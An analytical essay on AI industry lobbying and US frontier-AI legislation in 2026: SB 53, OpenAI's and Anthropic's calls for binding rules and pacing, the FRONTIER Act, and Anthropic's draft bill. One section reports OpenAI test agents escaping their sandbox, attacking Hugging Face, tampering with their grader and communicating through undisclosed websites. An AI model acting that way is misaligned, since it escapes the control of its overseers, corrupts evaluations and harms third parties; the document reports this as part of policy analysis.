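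The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use the excuse without disclosing it. If Anthropic thinks the industry's risks are high and justifies going ahead by comparing itself with competitors, it has to publish the comparison and describe what it did to encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve. But outside reviewers have to examine a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply.

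SB 53 did not prevent the change, since it lets developers weaken their frameworks. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in a separate document, so its promise to pause had apparently remained voluntary. In the new policy, Anthropic wrote that the best solution would probably be outside bodies that decide whether each frontier developer's safety case is adequate. It had not asked legislators for such bodies in July 2025. The transparency law it proposed then would have required Anthropic to announce that it was dropping the promise, which it did anyway, but would not have required it or any of its competitors to pause.

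## September 2026: calls for mandatory rules and a slower pace

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to make safety rules mandatory. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a proposal asking the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause less than seven months earlier. By the end of the month, both companies had also signed an unenforceable White House accord.

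### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's proposals for SB 53

In July, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents escaped their isolated test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading them.

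OpenAI voluntarily revealed its part in the attack. The incident fell outside the disclosure rules of California's SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explained.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend the law. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around a company's internal controls, and promptly notify in writing any organisation whose protected systems a model had broken into.

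A law with these terms would have covered OpenAI's own failure, which counts in the company's favour. But OpenAI was already paying for such safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The amendments would make its competitors pay for them too. Darren Kimura, the AI executive who warned that the proposals could give OpenAI a moat, saw no contradiction in also thinking that the protections might be necessary.

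OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended, which left little time to amend a law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed a year earlier, still welcomed it. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is new to policymakers, and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI. He found the company's statement that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny".

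### OpenAI's statement of 9 September

Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules, based on what models can do, before it adjourned in December.

The rules would require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and reports of serious incidents. Developers would have to demonstrate that their safeguards work and monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intentions. The rules would apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws and work with other developers on voluntary standards, which Lehane said should complement binding rules and not replace them.

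OpenAI had already asked Congress in June to require federal evaluations, and Lehane had added audits and incident reports in July. In September he went further on pace, writing that governments should establish shared standards for when development should slow or stop. According to The Next Web, he also told the Guardian that the federal law should include a pause mechanism. He did not say who would decide that a company had to stop. If a regulator could make that decision, OpenAI would be calling for something close to the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025. If each company decided for itself, the mechanism would add little to companies' existing policies.

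Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, listed mandatory alignment tests before deployment among OpenAI's demands. But Lehane mentioned such a test only as something OpenAI had introduced internally for GPT-6 Astra, its newest model, and did not ask Congress to require it.

Lehane was also more relaxed about state laws than in July, when he had warned of "policy creep". He now wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". But he did not say whether a federal law should override stricter state laws, as OpenAI had wanted in June, so his statement doesn't show that the company had accepted floor preemption.

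### The four California bills

Lehane endorsed four bills that California's Legislature had already passed. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and said it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities we have seen".

| Bill | What it does | OpenAI's earlier position | Stage when Lehane endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Lets the state designate independent organisations to assess AI systems | Preferred to have such assessments required by federal law | Passed; Newsom signed it the same day |
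| AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029 and sets standards for their independence | Lehane gave none | Passed; Newsom signed it the same day |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, parental controls, risk assessments and independent audits for companion chatbots that minors use | Had recently signalled support | Passed; Newsom signed it the next day |
| AB 1864 | Makes gene-synthesis companies follow federal screening standards | Lehane gave none | Passed; on its way to Newsom |

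Lehane did not identify the bills OpenAI had previously declined to endorse. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, an AFP report, said OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four, but it didn't name them either. If AFP is right, Lehane's wording understated how far the company had moved. SB 1119 is the clearest case of support before 9 September, because OpenAI had published a separate post calling it a strong framework for young people's safety.

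Most of this support came too late to help the bills through the Legislature. Both chambers passed SB 813 in final votes on 30 August, 67–6 and 39–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, so by 9 September OpenAI could influence only the governor. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53 late, but four days before the Assembly voted.

Newsom almost certainly signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on Wednesday, 9 September, although Stanciuc put the signing on Tuesday, 8 September. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives the date as 9 September, and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* and a Reuters report in The Standard all give the day as Wednesday.

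The two auditing laws place little burden on OpenAI. They regulate who may carry out an audit but don't require any developer to have one, and Mondaq notes that a company that does get an audit may reduce its legal liability. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed both bills because it thought a separate Californian regime would fragment the rules. OpenAI had made much the same argument against SB 1047 in 2024, so supporting the bills was a real change of position, even if compliance was easy.

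The laws could become more demanding. On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to implement parts of them about a year early and to consider a government-verified "kill switch" and assessors placed inside frontier companies.

### Why OpenAI asked for more

Lehane's own explanation was the jump in capabilities. He cited Astra and new research in which agents completed tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. This jump is a good reason to want independent assessors and screening of synthetic DNA orders, but it explains support for parental controls on chatbots less well. Models also became much more capable between 2023 and 2025, when OpenAI was asking for less regulation, although OpenAI could reply that AI had not yet begun to speed up AI research.

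The Hugging Face attack better explains the details of OpenAI's proposal, since the monitoring and notice rules closely match what went wrong. Reuters later reported in The Standard that OpenAI's agents had communicated through more than ten websites that the company had not disclosed. The agents had also hijacked a German website in the spring, and company officials had known about it for weeks without telling the public. These revelations made it hard for OpenAI to argue that voluntary disclosure was enough. But the attack can't explain why OpenAI already wanted mandatory federal evaluations in June, a month before it happened.

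Reuters also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. A company in that position might want to reassure investors, or prefer one federal law to years of legal uncertainty. Three days later, however, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public that year and called doing so "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety, according to International Business Times Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. A listing in 2027 was still possible, so his statement weakens this explanation but does not rule it out.

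Political pressure probably matters more. Lehane wrote that "several serious frontier safety proposals" were taking shape in Congress, and a company that expects a law would rather help write it. Public opinion had shifted too. The journalist Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that popular anger about data centres had merged with fear of rogue agents after the attack.

These explanations are compatible, since OpenAI's leaders may have found that both the evidence and their interests favoured binding rules. The timing suggests that the company was already moving towards supporting such rules in the spring and that the attack sped up the shift. Lehane wrote that OpenAI expected to support federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he named no federal bill, so Congress could not yet hold him to anything specific.

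### Start-ups and open models

AFP reported that critics close to the White House accused the companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. Lehane answered that the rules should not cover start-ups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He also said frontier safety policy should not become a way to restrict open models, most of which he thought competed on cost and control rather than raw capability.

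That is a reasonable answer for now, but it conflicts with Lehane's warning, in the same statement, that open models would "increasingly approach today's frontier". If Congress set a fixed capability threshold, those models would eventually cross it, and the rules would cover many more than a handful of laboratories. If the threshold rose with the frontier, the rules would always cover a few leading companies, but models as dangerous as today's best would become exempt. OpenAI can't both base the rule on danger and permanently exempt everyone else, so critics have good reason to ask which it would give up.

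### Amodei's argument about speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He wanted developers to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, rather than halt training, and thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

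Anthropic had applied the level-playing-field argument to disclosure when it endorsed SB 53. Amodei now applied it to the speed of development. A company loses few customers by publishing a safety framework, but it might lose many by releasing a model six months after a rival. He wrote that commercial incentives could create "a race to the bottom", and that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

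| Step | Who has to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company | Any company can start alone; Amodei wanted governments to require it of the others | Keeping the evaluators independent |
| Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on progress | Developers together, with government help for some kinds of agreement | Antitrust law |
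| Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments | Checking that each side complies |

Anthropic committed to the first step. Evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and would check whether Anthropic followed its stated practices. That would help competitors trust one another's promises, but evaluators can only confirm that a company has slowed down, not make it slow down.

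Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) judged this commitment credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality and some freedom to manage itself, while the other two steps would bind competitors as well. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

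The evaluators may still not be independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator, while Anthropic chose and paid Accenture. He named the research organisation METR as another possible evaluator. The American Conservative objected that METR received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. These ties are a good reason to have a public body choose the evaluators, though they don't show that METR would hide bad results.

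The second step runs into antitrust law, which forbids competitors from unreasonably restraining trade. Courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, and Holland & Knight warned that a pact to slow AI development might count as such an agreement. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own schedule. Amodei therefore suggested that governments waive the antitrust rules or mediate. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had examined the antitrust obstacle in June, before Amodei's essay.

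A law that set the pace directly would avoid the problem, because competitors would not have to agree. In a later passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies "the most effective method of pacing", since it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, and he wanted companies to develop standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

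For the third step, he proposed four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He based the higher levels on the Cold War treaties that limited missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* pointed out a difficulty with this approach. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

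The legislators behind the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois also wanted a verified slowdown. Eight days before Amodei's essay, they called for an independently verified agreement on pace, according to Capitol Releases' *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026). They had no models to sell, so commercial advantage can't explain their call.

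### Could the leaders slow down by themselves?

David Sacks replied to Amodei and Altman on 13 September in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote, arguing that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models were frightening. He also argued that restraint was good business, because lawsuits and customers already punished unreliable models. If they insisted on regulation first, he said, he would take it as "another bid for regulatory capture".

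Sacks was right that neither company needs a law to delay its own model. OpenAI had recently paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks without one. But two companies are enough to create the competitive problem that Amodei described, however far behind everyone else is. Sacks suggested that the two "agree not to build" superintelligence, which is the kind of agreement most likely to break antitrust law, yet in the same post he told them to stop pretending that they needed relief from that law.

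Altman took a position between them. He welcomed a federal framework but wrote on 13 September that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported. Such restraint has limits. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) noted that OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also reported that OpenAI released Astra even though outside testers had told the company they could not tell whether it was safe.

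Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so a slowdown imposed on everyone might preserve its lead. He agreed that competition made AI more dangerous but did not think the industry should police itself. His point about Anthropic's interests is fair, but it doesn't explain why companies that were behind would support a slowdown.

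### Which rivals agreed

Altman made the firmest commitment, agreeing that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promising to give independent evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared an earlier interview in which he proposed that competitors review one another's models before release. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later said that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address much of Amodei's concern, because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Musk also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, which rented data-centre capacity from him.

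*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the "right path forward". He linked it to his own proposal for an industry body that would test frontier models before release. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but added that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example supports Sacks's view that a company can restrain itself, but it doesn't show that a company would accept a delay long enough to lose its place in the market.

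The governments whose help Amodei needed were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to preserve American dominance.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* said the executives endorsed a federal vision that favoured self-regulation over government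 oversight.

That description may fit the accord without fitting every company that signed it. A company can make a voluntary promise while waiting for a law, as several of these firms said they were doing at the White House in 2023. Refusing to sign would also have meant snubbing a president whose government buys AI and decides where companies may sell chips. So signing doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped wanting binding rules.

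Signing the accord doesn't show that a company wanted mandatory rules. Meta signed the same document as Anthropic two weeks after Zuckerberg had questioned the need for an industry-wide slowdown, so outsiders can't tell from the signatures which companies would welcome a law. If OpenAI later cited the accord as a reason for Congress to wait, it would contradict Lehane, who had written three weeks before the accord that voluntary commitments were not enough. Anthropic did not treat the accord as a substitute for legislation. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law.

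## October to December 2026: Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would let the government stop a dangerous model if a federal judge agreed, and it would override parts of the state laws that Anthropic had supported. Several advocates of regulation judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in the House in July.

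### The FRONTIER Act and its June predecessor

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that this idea had already brought Trahan considerable criticism. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the clause could override three state laws on frontier developers. The draft also included a version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, one of the federal bills OpenAI had said it supported when it opposed SB 1047.

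By mid-June, groups representing industry, civil society and labor had all publicly opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

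The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same compute threshold as SB 53. Its duties increase with the company's size, measured over the previous three years.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
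| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | All of these, plus a published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration and regular reports on internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | All of these, plus continuing assessment by an evaluator that the government licenses |

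The FRONTIER Act would cover most of the well-funded laboratories whose low sales exempt them from the main duties in California and New York. But the Commerce Department could raise the Act's thresholds, not lower them. If training methods improve and a dangerous model needs less computing power, as Altman expected in 2023, the department would have to ask Congress for a lower threshold.

The bill also addresses the main gap in SB 53, which lets a company comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them at least once a year. Anthropic had suggested a similar approach in October 2024.

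A large developer's yearly auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. A very large developer's evaluator also judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Because the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient. To counter this, Commerce would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it.

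The standard that evaluators apply is vaguer. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill doesn't say how to compare, for example, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic, so a developer that expects enormous benefits could defend a considerable risk. The developer must also explain how it will respond to each recommendation, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to follow them.

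Most violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the companies' reports could sue to collect the fines, so states would still have a role in enforcement even where they lost the power to write rules.

### Emergency orders and preemption in the FRONTIER Act

The bill's strongest provision would let the secretary of commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. If an evaluator concluded, for example, that a model was about to let criminals carry out a cyberattack costing several billion dollars, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the secretary. The secretary could then issue a provisional order, without hearing from the company first if there was no time.

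That order could last up to 45 days. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, which the secretary or a chosen officer would conduct. To continue the ban, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written reasons, good for 90 days and renewable. Only then could the company challenge it in court on ordinary legal grounds, although it could bring a constitutional claim earlier. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

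This power is narrower than the licensing Altman proposed in 2023, because a company would not need permission to release a model. It would still allow officials to act before any harm occurs, which neither California nor New York has empowered its officials to do.

The bill also makes these orders the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if officials used another law for that purpose. The FRONTIER Act already had this limit when news reports in October treated a similar one as a notable feature of Anthropic's draft.

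In return for these federal rules, states would lose the power to impose new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. This ceiling preemption has no end date, whereas the June draft would have suspended state laws for three years. States could still pass laws on child safety, how people and businesses use AI, and what their own agencies buy. They could also apply laws that don't single out AI developers.

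### The Senate draft and the laboratories' positions

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, quotes six members of Congress and mentions no company.

OpenAI had published its own federal blueprint on 2 June, two days before the first House draft. Khan (2026) noted in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that Altman met congressional leaders the same week. The FRONTIER Act contained the independent assessments and incident reports that OpenAI later asked Congress to require, and the preemption it had wanted in June. Yet Lehane did not name the act or any other federal bill in his statement of 9 September. OpenAI may have been avoiding a commitment while the Senate worked on a rival text, but it had passed up a chance to support a bill that already met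 many of its requests.

The Senate text came from Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to Semafor, Cruz described it as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and AI labs and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft before its release. Outsiders therefore could not see what each company asked for. Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a much stricter bill that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development.

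Anthropic may have slowed the Senate negotiations. *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*, a Newsquawk item for investors, relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' agreement on hold. The claim comes from unnamed sources. Without knowing what the disagreements were about, it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

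### Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework

In June, Anthropic had set out what it wanted from a federal law in its Advanced AI Framework. The framework asked for much more than the transparency law the company had outlined in July 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would let governments block or deter the release of models posing a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

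Anthropic's draft bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Each developer would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it. Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to keep companies from choosing the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

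Anthropic (2026) also wrote that courts should read any preemption of state law narrowly, resolve doubts in favour of the states, and not treat compliance with federal rules as a defence against lawsuits under state law. It added, "Absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate." In a separate post, Anthropic called the framework "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date".

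### The draft that Politico published

The October draft would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Most of this resembled state law, but the provisions on evaluators and the power to stop a model were new.

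CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that evaluators would register with Commerce and periodically assess each developer. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. If an evaluator found an "imminent enumerated risk", it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Commerce would then have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to stop the model, and show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model.

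In the comparison below, the FRONTIER Act's provisions come from its text, and those of Anthropic's draft come from CNA, Baker Botts and Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them and can revoke the licence | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Federal standards | Commerce sets minimum rules for frameworks and evaluators, and can update them | Commerce can't set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
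| Warning of imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Size of harm needed to stop a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of harm | Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evading control |
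| Who can stop a model | The secretary of commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Role of the court | Reviews a final order and can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question itself, "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators |
| Other federal action | Bars action on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk | Bars other agencies from suspending a model |
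| State laws on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overrides new obligations, with no end date | Overrides them |
| State orders suspending a model | Not among the three subjects it takes from states | Bars them on catastrophic-risk grounds |

The two bills set the same threshold of harm, although Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) presented it as Anthropic's idea. Mother Jones was right that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, but neither could an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would still require developers to report and undergo outside evaluation. Anthropic's narrower list of dangers deserves more criticism. According to published accounts, the draft would not let a court stop a model for helping someone make a chemical or nuclear weapon.

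### Did the draft break Anthropic's June promise on state laws?

In June, Anthropic said that states should keep full authority to legislate if there was no strong federal law. Whether its draft bill was consistent with that statement depends on whether the federal law it proposed would have been strong. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that the draft contradicted the statement, which is too simple because the statement was conditional.

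Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that under Anthropic's June framework, Congress should not override state law unless the federal law "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". The October draft did not meet that condition in at least two respects. The framework called for a system for rating and assigning evaluators, but the draft let evaluators certify themselves. The framework would also have let governments act on a significant risk, but the draft required the risk to be imminent and a judge to agree.

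Bores added that some state laws were stricter than the draft on reporting deadlines, internal use and the kinds of risk covered. By Anthropic's own June standard, the draft should therefore not have overridden state laws on these subjects.

Anthropic can fairly say that its bill was a discussion draft, which it was not asking Congress to pass unchanged. But the draft offered preemption, the part of the bargain that the industry and many Republicans wanted most, and left out some of Anthropic's own safety conditions. That gives the company less to trade for those conditions later.

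### What the critics objected to

The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. That post of his gave no reasons, but others went through the provisions.

Hashim's main complaint was that the draft would make dangerous models hard to stop. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to the court, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of not issuing the order. He added that Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

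The court would have to consider one side's losses but could choose whether to consider the other's. This treats the two sides unequally, though a judge would presumably think about the catastrophe anyway, since the case would be about it. Listing both sides' losses would easily fix this.

Calvin thought that combining federal limits with preemption could leave the public with less protection than it already had. State courts can order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and the draft appeared to remove that power when the danger was catastrophic. Eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until there were adequate safeguards, as thezvi reported that month. Anthropic's draft could have prevented courts from granting such requests, even against OpenAI, its largest competitor.

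The draft's rules for evaluators would have created the kind of race to the bottom that Anthropic wanted to prevent among developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. A careful evaluator would take longer, find more problems and lose customers to a careless one. Anthropic might still choose a demanding evaluator, but Bullock asked whether it trusted OpenAI to do the same. A company that wants a level playing field on safety should want every competitor's evaluator to be equally strict.

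Hashim also objected that the rules could not adapt. Commerce could not raise the standard for safe models, and states could not fill the gap, so every improvement would require another act of Congress. William Buzbee had made this argument against regulatory ceilings in 2007, and it applies with more force to a technology that Anthropic expected to change greatly within a year. The FRONTIER Act's preemption faces the same objection, but the act would at least let an official update the federal rules.

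### Charlie Bullock's defence and the case for a judge

Bullock was less hostile than the others. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing actual legislation, which he said was more than other frontier laboratories had done. OpenAI had only asked Congress for a law in general terms. Bullock praised the draft's requirement that developers employ auditors continuously, and its rules giving auditors access to information, though the FRONTIER Act also requires continuing assessment. Hashim, too, found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI systems that automate AI research.

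Bullock still thought it weaker in two important areas, the power to write rules and the power to shut down a model in an emergency. He suggested that someone who took safety seriously might weaken these powers anyway, because they are the ones a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse.

On 27 February and 3 March 2026, Trump and his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They told federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record justifying these actions as "slim".

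In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export-control law. Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could have issued a provisional order lasting up to 45 days before Anthropic could get ordinary court review. He would have had to conclude that a catastrophic risk was imminent, but his own department would have heard the first appeal. A developer in Anthropic's position has good reason to want a judge involved early, whatever it thinks about safety. The public does too, because a government that can shut down a company on weak evidence can also use that threat to extract favours.

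This argument supports court review, but not every limit in the draft. Congress could let Commerce stop a model immediately and require a judge to approve the order within a few days. It could also tell the judge to weigh the danger on both sides. Distrust of the Trump administration may explain why Anthropic didn't want Commerce to license evaluators, because a hostile official could withdraw the licence of any evaluator that approved Anthropic's models. That distrust doesn't explain why the draft would stop state courts from suspending dangerous models, since state judges don't answer to the president.

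The draft might not have prevented a repeat of June. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place, so Commerce could have tried to use export law against Anthropic again. The FRONTIER Act may offer better protection because it prevents officials from using other laws to restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. However, officials could avoid that limit by giving a different reason.

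Mowshowitz drew a harsher conclusion, that Anthropic feared rules against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. His view describes the text fairly well. It doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped caring about safety, because a company that expects officials to misuse a power may think weakening it makes everyone safer. But the weakened provisions would have protected every developer, including the reckless competitors Anthropic had been warning about.

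### Anthropic's reply

Cimino answered the critics on the weekend after the leak. He said Anthropic had turned its framework into legislative language because policymakers had asked to see it, and had shared the text with a few offices. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing AI development were too new to put into a bill.

On preemption, Cimino accepted that the wording needed to change and said Anthropic would make it clearer that states should keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said the draft preserved state laws on whistleblowers, children and liability. He explained that some members of Congress would vote for a law only if it limited other regulation.

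He was less accurate in saying that since 2024 Anthropic had supported overriding state safety laws only in exchange for a "very strong" federal standard. In June 2025, Amodei was willing to let a federal transparency standard replace state laws, and Anthropic proposed a light version of such a standard the following month.

On model blocking, Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent dangers in workplaces and chemical plants, and wanted to prevent abuse of a substantial power. He conceded that the bar should not be so high that the government never used the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace and chemical dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue afterwards. He added that even workplace-safety law lets the government get a temporary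 court order without notifying the company first.

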